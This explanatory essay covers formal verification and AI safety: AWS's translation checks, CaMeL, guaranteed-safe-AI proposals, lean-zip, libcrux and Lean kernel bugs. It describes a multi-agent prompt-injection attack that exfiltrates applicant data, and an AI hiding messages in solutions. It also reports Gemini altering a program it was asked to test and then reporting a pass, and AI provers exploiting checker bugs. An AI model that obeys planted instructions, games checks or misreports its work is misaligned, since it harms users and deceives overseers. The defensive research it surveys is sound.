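Suppose that the solver is never wrong and that the translation captures the meaning of 95% of exchanges. In the other 5%, the solver is checking a mistranslation, so its verdict is right only by luck. The guarantee for the whole check therefore can't exceed 95%. If the solver were right only 99% of the time, the figure would be 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, so proving the solver perfect adds about one percentage point.

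Other errors lower the figure further. If the policy rules are also right for only 95% of questions, the guarantee falls to about 90%. If an answer contains five claims, each with an independent 5% chance of mistranslation, all five translations are right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

AWS tries to catch mistranslations by having three language models translate each exchange. Unless all three agree, the default setting returns "translation ambiguous". If each model were wrong 5% of the time and independently of the others, all three would be wrong together about once in 8,000 exchanges. In An and colleagues' test, requiring agreement reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, a much smaller reduction than we would expect if the errors were independent. All three models can mistranslate an unclear sentence in the same way, and because they translate into the same policy rules, they can't correct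 an error in those rules. Requiring agreement also cut the share of valid answers recognised from 28% to 14.9%.

A small outside test shows how disagreement appears to a customer. For tecRacer's *The cure?* (2025), a consultant invented an insurer that covers zombie attacks and ran the checks twice on almost exactly the same question. The first run returned "valid" and the second "translation ambiguous". The second result is cautious and would have done no harm, but the differing results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool is "not guessing".

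Singh, Ganguly and colleagues at AWS have since studied the translation problem, and in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) they call translation "an independent point of failure". They collected 950 language-model translations of problems that had a reference translation. In 260 cases, the solver gave the same verdict for the model's translation as for the reference, although the two translations weren't logically equivalent. For example, if a translator writes "less than" instead of "greater than", both versions may be satisfiable, so the verdict doesn't reveal the mistake.

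One language model was trained to score translations without seeing the reference translation. Given one faithful and one unfaithful translation, it scored the faithful one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a vote among five translations. This is an improvement, but the scorer is another neural network and has no guarantee of its own. The reference translations may also miss what the original writer meant.

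In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) observe that a rule for blocking bad configurations needn't match its author's intention exactly, as long as it is at least as strict. For example, language models might translate the instruction that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated" as requiring any valid credentials, certificates from both sides, or certificates plus a signed token. A solver sorts these candidates from strictest to loosest. The method then moves from a stricter rule to a looser one only if a language model judges that the extra cases the looser rule allows still satisfy the instruction. If the model wrongly accepts those cases, the rule can let a violation through, whereas wrongly rejecting them leaves the rule stricter than necessary.

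In 20 cases that experts judged, this method never chose an unsafe rule, whereas picking the most common translation led to an unsafe rule in 5. AWS's product withholds a verdict when its translators disagree, so it should do better than a simple vote. In 152 more statements, Acar and Goldweber found 3 unsafe choices by their method, but there may be others, because they inspected only the cases that another language model had flagged. Their safety theorem has a machine-checked proof, but the theorem assumes that the language model never gives a wrong "yes". As of November 2026, the best method from AWS's researchers reduces the translation problem to smaller judgments that a language model still has to get right.

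### Keeping instructions apart from data

AWS's list of exclusions includes *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. This matters most for *agents*, which are models that can use tools. An agent that summarises web pages and sends emails might come across a page with a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this with two language models and a conventional program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

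1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the outside material, and writes a short program that lists which tools to use and in what order.
2. A quarantined model handles the outside material, for example by summarising a document. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks every use of a tool against security policies. One such policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

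CaMeL guarantees that the agent's actions stay within a plan made only from the user's request and other trusted information, and that every tool call follows its policies. Outside material can influence which of the plan's branches the agent takes, but it can't add new ones. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, with little loss in the agent's performance on ordinary work.

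The planning model can still misunderstand the request, and text in a document can still make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the agent would then deliver to the right person. Someone also has to write the policies, and without them the guarantee covers only the plan.

CaMeL's guarantee was for a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent hand out work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data and the second had it summarised, and neither changed its plan. But the second agent's request to the third included the summary, which still contained the planted instruction. The third agent treated that request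 as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Each agent kept to its CaMeL guarantee, which assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. That assumption fails when the "user" is another agent passing on text from a database. Peters-Gill and colleagues had configured no security policies, so the experiment tested only the guarantee about plans. They also proved, under mild assumptions, that any such system with multiple agents and an untrusted data source breaks that guarantee for the system as a whole. CaMeL was designed for single agents, so this composition gap is an overreading only if someone advertises a whole system as secure because each agent uses CaMeL.

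Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL still cut the attack success rate in the researchers' tests from 12.9% to 0.2%. That average doesn't show how often an attacker who knew about the gap would succeed. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels, so that no planning model reads the data. It reduced the rate to 0.0%. The agents completed fewer tasks as a result, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

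## Proposals for provably safe AI and the dispute over them, 2023 to 2026

CaMeL's guarantee covers only an agent's tool calls, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on what happens after them. Since 2023, a group of researchers has proposed the far more ambitious goal of proving that an AI system's effects on the world will stay within acceptable limits. Their critics include people who work on formal verification.

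### Machines that demand a proof

The boldest plan came from Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. A complete checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. People could therefore let a powerful AI that they don't trust do the finding, and trust only the checker. The plan has three steps:

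1. AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms, as neural networks do now.
2. AI systems turn these into programs, each with a proof that it meets a specification that people control. An older name for this is *proof-carrying code*.
3. Manufacturers adopt a worldwide standard under which powerful chips run only code that carries such a proof. Drones, laboratory machines and other dangerous equipment get similar checks, built into tamper-resistant hardware.

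"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI", by Tegmark and Omohundro, bases its argument for "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The theorem implies that if a statement is true in every possible world that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find.

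The argument holds for a fully described digital computer, which has a finite number of states that could in principle all be checked. It is much weaker for the physical world, where a missing proof shows only that some world consistent with the axioms violates the property, and that world may not be ours. If the axioms describe a lock but omit that the door is steel, nobody can prove that the door keeps burglars out, though it may. The argument is therefore itself an overreading, because it applies a fact about computers to everything around them.

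### The world model, the specification and the verifier

Both authors then joined fifteen others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, one of Reluplex's creators, in a broader and more careful proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system by three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or limits the probability that it doesn't. One form of the guarantee is

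∀w ∈ W: Pr(the system violates S in w) ≤ δ

where W is the set of worlds the model allows, S is the specification and δ is the risk that society will accept.

Advocates of provably safe AI think their approach helps prevent people from reading a guarantee too broadly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, verification can cover only relations between inputs and outputs, as with the ACAS Xu properties, but people usually care about outcomes. Their definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. The assumptions are also written down, so regulators and the public can challenge them, as they can with other safety-critical technology.

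Dalrymple and colleagues use the word "guaranteed" to cover a wide range of assurance. They rank each part of a system on a scale. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from casual testing to proofs short enough for a person to read. The definition also includes "asymptotic" guarantees, in which an estimate of the risk would become correct if the verifier ran forever. An estimate taken after a week may have missed the worst cases.

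The proposals put a gatekeeper between the neural network and the world, and the gatekeeper lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof. They mostly do not try to prove things about a large network itself, and there is little dispute about this choice. Hatfield-Dodds considers models with billions of parameters far beyond the reach of verification tools. Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, calls proofs about the learned network a nonstarter, and Omohundro agrees that such proofs are unlikely to work for today's language models. Even for tiny networks on a toy problem, the computation needed for the best proofs in a 2024 attempt grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much computation.

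### Whether anyone can validate the world model

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program-testing library, sees a substantial difficulty in getting from the properties people want to a specification, from the specification to an implementation, and from the implementation to reality. In Hatfield-Dodds's view, a world model has only moved the problem "around a bit", because somebody now has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

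Andrew Dickson made the longest case against the proposals in 2024. Like Fetzer in 1988, Dickson argued that proofs don't apply to the physical world, and added that any model of it precise enough to support proofs will be a rough approximation. For the Perseverance Mars lander, engineers proved that the onboard software would run correctly, but nobody proved anything about the landing. Biology is even harder to model. Dickson noted that simulating one exceptionally simple cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit of research in 2022, while a human body has trillions of cells. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state in enormous detail.

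In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) defends the 2024 proposal, arguing that a world model doesn't have to be exact but must be sound, meaning that every statement in it is true. A model that includes only the statement that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a safety proof without predicting the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing a range of actions each person might take and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

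With this approach, measurements need not be perfect, and not every biological question needs a simulated body. But it does not settle how to choose the range. A range that is too narrow allows accidents, as with the car whose shield assumed dry roads, while one that is too wide makes the verifier reject nearly everything. Ammann's encouraging example is a Google DeepMind table tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann acknowledges that there is no certified limit on the simplification's error.

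Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to account for doubt about the model. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a plan that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in a million and one step per second, this comes to about 92% for a day and almost zero for a year. That is a good reason for their suggestion to approve an AI's actions only for short periods, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. Ammann describes a variant in which the verifier looks only a couple of steps ahead and checks that a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. Where such a backup exists, this is a fair answer to Dickson's complaint that guarantees might hold only over short periods.

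But ε has to come from experience, which may not carry over to a powerful AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their project to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory eventually brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But an AI that tries thousands of plans and keeps those that pass the verifier can easily end up with plans that pass because of an error in the world model, even without any intent to deceive. The loads on a bridge aren't selected in this way. The 2024 paper warns of this effect in safety specifications, where a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The same reasoning applies to the world model.

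Both sides like monitoring a system in use and switching to a backup when the world departs from the model. A reply under Ammann's post, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, calls this an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Taken literally, that is wrong, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether its conditions still hold. Still, if an expert can make this objection, a member of the public who hears "guaranteed safe" is unlikely to think of conditions. One researcher who works on these methods wrote in the same discussion that the name is a misnomer for one imperfect layer of protection among several.

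Advocates also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them. This is a strong argument for stating assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are true, and a team that relies on testing could state its assumptions too.

### A DNA synthesiser from theorem to world

Machines that build DNA to order could help someone make a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that provably safe infrastructure could stop such an attack at every stage. For example, AI systems for biochemical design would not produce designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds thought this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

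Omohundro replied, in a comment under Ammann's post, that they had never proposed an automatic test of which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and the proof would show only that an AI can't make the machine produce anything else. This is far more feasible, but it doesn't match the sentence about biochemical design. Dalrymple and colleagues also go beyond a list in their example, where an AI uses a model of how molecules cause disease to verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit.

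The version with the list is the easiest to defend. Its theorem would be that the control program passes a sequence to the synthesis hardware only if the sequence is on the list the program has been given. People could prove that with existing tools. But the intended conclusion is that nobody can start an epidemic with DNA from such machines, which also requires everything in the table to hold.

| What must be true | What could go wrong | Evidence that would replace proof |
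|---|---|---|
| The program has the board's list | Someone forges the board's digital signature | Years of failed attempts to break the signature scheme |
| This machine runs the proved program | A chip has been altered, or someone has wired around the controller | Inspections and attempts to tamper with sample machines |
| The hardware makes the sequence it receives | Chemical errors change the product | Reading back the DNA in samples of the output |
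| Every sequence on the list is harmless | The board makes a mistake | Laboratory studies and expert judgement |
| Approved sequences stay harmless when joined | A user assembles short, innocent pieces into a virus | Studies of possible combinations, and checks on what customers order |
| Other machines have the same protection | A user buys an older machine or builds one | Licensing, market surveys and police work |

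Dickson raised the problem in the second row, asking how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann answered that cryptography can tie a certificate to a particular device, and accepted that people then have to trust the device's hardware. Omohundro's version includes sensors that destroy the machine's secret keys if someone opens it. These measures make an attack harder, but the claim that the sensors detect every kind of tampering depends on physical tests or on another model.

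The fifth row is a composition gap, and a better proof about the control program would not close it. A board could refuse to approve short pieces, but researchers routinely order them. The theorem is still useful because it would rule out an AI exploiting a bug in the control program, which may be a large share of the danger if AI systems become very good at finding bugs.

Ammann sketches a way to judge sequences without a list. For a proposed virus, one would model whether any protein it codes for could pair with any protein on the surface of human cells to let the virus into a cell. If no pair could, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution. The test replaces the board's judgement with a model, so somebody would need laboratory evidence that the model never misses a dangerous pair. It also covers only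 infection, whereas the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes toxic chemicals. Ammann presents the idea as an illustration and says it is too hard for current technology.

### A theorem that says it cannot be done

Other researchers have used proofs against the hope of safe AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. They define the three terms as follows:

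- A system is *safe* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if, for every problem that a person can provably solve, it has at least some chance of solving it too.

The simplest case of the proof concerns a system A that is used to judge whether computer programs always finish. Someone writes a program G that queries A about G itself. If A answers that G finishes, G runs forever, and if A gives any other answer, G stops at once. A safe system can never answer that G finishes, because the answer would be false, so G does finish. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove something that A can never output, which means that A is not an AGI by the third definition.

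The argument adapts Alan Turing's and Kurt Gödel's results from the 1930s, and it is correct. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to planning problems and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of firm answers. But "safe", "trusted" and "AGI" have unusual meanings here. A system that truthfully explains how to make nerve gas counts as safe. A system that outperforms every living scientist is not an AGI if it can't answer one question designed to trip it up. A second AI that trusts A could easily answer the same question, because G queries only A. The person's advantage also depends entirely on the assumption that A is safe, which is what "trusted" means here.

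Panigrahy and Sharan state that looser versions of the three ideas may well be compatible. A reader who concludes that mathematicians have proved advanced AI must be dangerous has overlooked a specification gap, this time erring toward pessimism. The theorem also does little to weaken the proposals above, because a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program that anyone could write. It can reject any program submitted without a proof, and little would be lost if it rejected G.

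An earlier paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), makes a stronger claim with weaker support. It states that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. Part of its support is a remark by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that such a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. That is a reason to doubt a world model, but it doesn't prove that safety proofs can't exist. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that present physics is accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. New physics seems a minor problem compared with the amount of computation needed to work out what the known laws imply for a cell.

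### Whether narrow domains are enough

Ammann limits the proposal to areas that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. It is meant for AI that is too dangerous to use directly but can't yet discover new physics by thought alone. Ammann argues that many narrow applications could still together be very valuable, especially if they protect the infrastructure that a hostile AI would attack.

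The reply that appears to be by Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach can work, but to the need for rigorous guarantees for advanced AI in general when arguing that it matters. The reply concedes that different advocates often make the two claims. The objection is still a good one, because a reader who combines the claims will expect guarantees for advanced AI in general that are only on offer for closed domains. The 2023 paper encourages that expectation by promising an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons", on condition that people impose these requirements and run only versions proved to meet them. Nobody has written a formal definition of lying that would make this condition possible to meet.

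An AI could hide a message in a correct solution, for instance to manipulate the engineer who reads it. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that no other solution meets the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. This requirement may restrict the AI to a narrow domain, because a problem such as designing a turbine has many acceptable solutions. For such problems, Ammann suggests limiting the choice among solutions. Commenters asked how much economically valuable work would qualify, and pointed out that the time an AI takes to answer can also carry information.

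Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that narrow tools would stay narrow. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best action, carries out that action and asks again. Omohundro replies that gatekeepers exist for this reason, since the agent would still need a proof for every action. That holds only for equipment with a gatekeeper, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want a worldwide hardware standard. Their guarantee therefore depends on governments and manufacturers cooperating, which a mathematical proof cannot ensure.

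The critical reply also called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair less than a year after the 2024 paper, and pointed to upcoming tests in projects funded by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared. In early 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was paying researchers to develop a language for world models that can express both known probabilities and cases where the probability is unknown. Such a language would make assumptions easier to write and inspect, but a convincing test would need something like a controller for part of a real electricity grid whose world model stayed accurate over months of operation, including on days when equipment failed.

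### What cheap proof changes

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon prove facts about programs much faster than people can. They were right about the direction, as machine-checked proofs have since become far easier to produce. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proving, but objected that modelling and specification are harder, and that an AI able to do those well might itself be the danger people wanted protection from.

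Ammann expects AI to help with modelling as well, by suggesting parts of a model and working out surprising consequences that reveal mistakes. But Ammann doesn't want AI to do all of it, because an untrustworthy system could build in an error and exploit it later. Experts would still have to read and understand the model, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't reduce that work.

The benefit of faster proof depends on how much of a project's work is proof. If a verified program takes 900 hours of proof and 100 hours of specification, making proof a hundred times faster cuts the total from 1,000 hours to 109. If a DNA project takes 100 hours of proof and 900 hours of biology, the same speedup cuts the total only to 901. Faster proof therefore helps most with software, where a short specification can need a very long proof. Ammann considers secure software reason enough to invest, since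 it would make AI systems harder to steal and infrastructure harder to attack. The critics in that discussion also welcomed better software security, though one of them would not call it an AI safety agenda in its own right.

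## Machine-checked code and proofs, 2025 and 2026

By early 2026, AI systems were writing proofs about practical software. Many of these proofs are in Lean, which is both a programming language and a *proof assistant*, a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks them.

In a talk titled *Lean*, De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, uses the example of proving that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove that 3 is odd, one writes the statement in Lean and supplies k = 1. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proof and would reject k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

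The kernel checks only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, so even when a proof passes, the specification may have a gap or the compiler may be faulty.

### The falling cost of proof

In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook took about 40 hours. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* applies this estimate to OpenAI's 166-page proof that settled a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. Based on the post's guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise it.

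The post says the cost fell by four orders of magnitude, but it compares people's working hours with the running time of a huge computation. A commenter estimated that the computing cost one or two million dollars, roughly the price of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On that estimate, the cost fell by a factor of about 13.

Proofs about programs now take less human effort too. De Moura wrote a three-line function that changes every value in a tree of data, then asked an AI for a more efficient version and a proof that the two always give the same result. The AI wrote 70 lines of code and proof without supervision.

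### What the fuzzers found in lean-zip

In February 2026, according to de Moura, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used library for compressing data, in Lean. The new version, lean-zip, passed the test suite. The AI then proved that

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, about a gigabyte.

De Moura introduced the theorem in the talk with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." A later slide showed the theorem with its size limit, which excludes very large files, so that overreading was small and easy to correct. But the theorem also covers decompression only for data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker would send a file made in some other way.

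*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how the blogger let a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent believed the code was perfect and gave up. The agent mostly used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs to see if anything breaks. It ran the program 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours and also wrote 48 attack files based on known flaws in zlib.

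None of this revealed a memory error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, in lean-zip's own Lean code, but the agent found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on for jobs such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it listed a false, enormous size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean up to April 2026.

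The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This code tries to reserve as much memory as the file specifies, without checking that amount against the file's real size, so a tiny file can crash it. The ordinary unzip program does make this check. Nobody had proved any theorems about this part of lean-zip.

The lack of memory errors in the rest is good news but weak evidence about the theorem. Lean's design already prevents most memory errors, so a Lean program with no theorems should also do well on this test. The theorem rules out wrong output, whereas the tools the blogger lists mainly detect crashes and memory errors.

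The post's headline overstates what Lean proved. Someone who reads that Lean proved a program correct and that a bug then turned up will expect a proved function to have failed, or the kernel to have accepted a bad proof, but neither happened. The blogger made the same mistake when describing the test, writing that the agent was left with "purely the verified code", although that code included the archive reader. On the other hand, the program that people could download did have a bug, and de Moura had said that "the code is correct" without saying which parts the proofs covered. The post's conclusion accurately places both bugs outside the proofs. One was in the archive reader, which the proofs did not cover, and the other was in the runtime, which is part of the trusted base.

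### libcrux and "verification theatre"

lean-zip was mainly a demonstration, but people already depend on libcrux, the cryptographic library that Cryspen develops. Its documentation, Cryspen's *libcrux*, carries the tagline "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library" above a warning that the library is still in pre-release. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) also quotes a promise of "the highest level of assurance". The post later puts "free of bugs" in quotation marks as Cryspen's claim, but the words seem to be Symbolic Software's own paraphrase. Cryspen's product page is more careful, saying that verification eliminates certain bugs "from large sections of its codebase".

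Kobeissi describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, of which only the nine in unverified code could directly affect users. One, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In hpke-rs, which encrypts messages, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library would then reuse a nonce, as devices did in the Wi-Fi attack of 2017, though few users would send that many messages with one key.

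Two more bugs concerned ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. At the lowest security level, a program checking signatures must reject any containing a number of size 130,994 or more. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports that libcrux mistakenly used a limit of 262,066. The signature format can't hold numbers above 131,072, so this check never rejected anything, and libcrux could accept signatures that other programs would refuse. Cryspen fixed both ML-DSA bugs in March 2026.

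The remaining four vulnerabilities were errors in specifications and proofs, and Symbolic Software doesn't report that they made the running code give wrong answers. One concerned ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys. One step in ML-KEM is to multiply a number by 3,329, divide by 2ᵈ and round to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing, and then round down. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down. With d = 1, it turned 0 into 832, when the correct result is 0.

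For d = 11, this formula agrees with the standard on more than two thirds of inputs, so Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) slightly overstates the error when it says the two disagree on every input. The code used the right formula, so any attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the error, whereas the post argues that completed proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. The error survived because the build system accepted the proof of a match without checking it. Yet a status table in the project's files listed the module as proved correct.

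Another proof relied on the false claim that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit into a single bit. The build system skipped the slow proofs by default, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that ever ran them. But Bhargavan wrote that any change must "reverify all the code before being merged".

In the ML-DSA proofs, a definition that was supposed to multiply x by y multiplied x by itself. The prover relied on *axioms*, statements accepted without proof, instead of the definition's contents. The axioms described multiplication correctly, so the mistake did not necessarily cause the prover to accept incorrect code. But the definition contradicted the axioms, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

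Whether anyone has found a bug in Cryspen's "verified code" therefore depends on whether the phrase includes specifications and proofs. The status table matters more than the wording, because it was meant to show users what was proved and was wrong for these modules.

Bhargavan describes modest benefits. Verification can rule out memory errors and subtle arithmetic mistakes in the proved modules, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. It does not guarantee that the compiled program's timing reveals no secrets. The work also uncovered problems that testing had missed. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) reports that it led the team to a timing flaw in their own code and then in other ML-KEM implementations. They introduced the post as an account of how they prove their code "panic free and functionally correct", and said near the end that they were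 still finishing the last proofs.

Cryspen has since changed some of its practices. In its *Security Policy*, it promises a public advisory for every bug-fix release from February 2026 onward. In May, RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) reported another way to make libcrux accept an invalid ML-DSA signature, but did not indicate whether the faulty function had a proof.

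Symbolic Software isn't a neutral judge, since it sells security audits and in May 2026 announced its own rival to hpke-rs. But anyone can check its findings in the public code. Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how carefully they documented their proofs, whether they ran them automatically when the code changed, and how clearly they explained the proofs' scope.

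Even a proof that has been run may be about a different program from the one it is meant to verify. Cryspen verifies Rust code by translating it into the proof language F* with a tool called hax. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five pieces of insecure Rust code that pass ordinary tests and that hax translates without a warning. In some of them, the translation changes the program's behaviour in ways that affect security. Someone could use this model gap to pass off insecure code as verified.

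### Proofs of the wrong statement

A kernel can check a proof completely even when the theorem isn't the one people wanted to prove. This happens in mathematics too. Researchers test AI provers on *benchmarks*, sets of problems that somebody has translated from ordinary language into Lean. The kernel checks each proof against the translated statement, which may differ from the original problem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five widely used benchmarks and their variants for bad translations. Some come from Lean's conventions. With natural numbers, Lean evaluates both 2 − 3 and 2/0 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning without warning.

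Other statements are *vacuous*, meaning that their assumptions can never all be true. In one problem, N was supposed to be the smallest number of steps after which a sequence repeats. The translation required that no smaller number work but did not exclude 0, and every sequence trivially repeats after 0 steps. No sequence could meet the assumptions, so any conclusion followed from them and the proof was easy.

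The search produced 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, though many of the warnings may be harmless. For 398 of them, the tools certified a serious defect, such as a false statement, a vacuous one or an unsound axiom. Half of those were axioms in a single benchmark. The same problem can appear in several variants, so these counts are not error rates.

Bad translations can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Two AI provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. A translation weaker than the original problem makes a prover look better. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of the Lean version of Problem 124 from a well-known list of Paul Erdős's problems. Until then, nobody had noticed that the Lean version was easier than the problem Erdős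 had in mind.

Dougherty and von Hippel (2026), in *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, warn that a badly chosen definition often makes a theorem accidentally trivial. For example, they say a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves what every program does could be "basically useless" if it assumes that the program eventually stops. An AI can also change the program it is asked to test. They once gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, then reported that the program had passed.

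AI can help find such mistakes, but people still have to sort the warnings. In a set of 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but about three quarters of its warnings were false alarms. De Moura expects AI to write proofs, code and even draft specifications, while people still read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what they meant. Careful reading would then matter more, because AI could quickly produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

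### When the checker is wrong

In the cases so far, Lean's kernel was right about what it checked, but in July 2026 it accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which was written with AI help and relied on a bug in the kernel.

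In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian posted extracts from the Lean developers' explanation. A data type in Lean can have parameters that it never uses. When the kernel simplified certain definitions, it dropped these parameters before checking them, so an attacker could hide a meaningless expression there. The bug allowed a proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never hold, from which any other statement can be proved. Kiran Gopinathan reduced an example of the bug to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

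Lean users can guard against such bugs by running a second, independently written kernel. The main independent kernel, nanoda, did not have this bug, but a week-old version of it also accepted the Collatz proof because of an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

The Collatz bug was the second kernel bug announced that month. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin had found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, but the Collatz bug did. Lean's August release fixed several more, including another that could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker.

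In September, Lean fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False, which Daniel Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. The nanoda kernel also accepted the false proof from one of them, so checking with a second kernel would not have helped. Another bug was in the runtime, like the overflow that the lean-zip test exposed. An attacker with at least 18 GB of free memory could push a 32-bit counter past its limit, which could corrupt the kernel's data.

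All three bugs needed deliberately constructed input. Lean's developers say the bugs matter for proofs from an untrusted source, but not for people who check only their own code. They are therefore little reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. But an AI prover should count as an untrusted source, since developers often train such systems by rewarding them for whatever the checker accepts. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an earlier bug that could make Lean report success when the kernel had not checked any theorem in the normal way. At least three of the proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on that bug.

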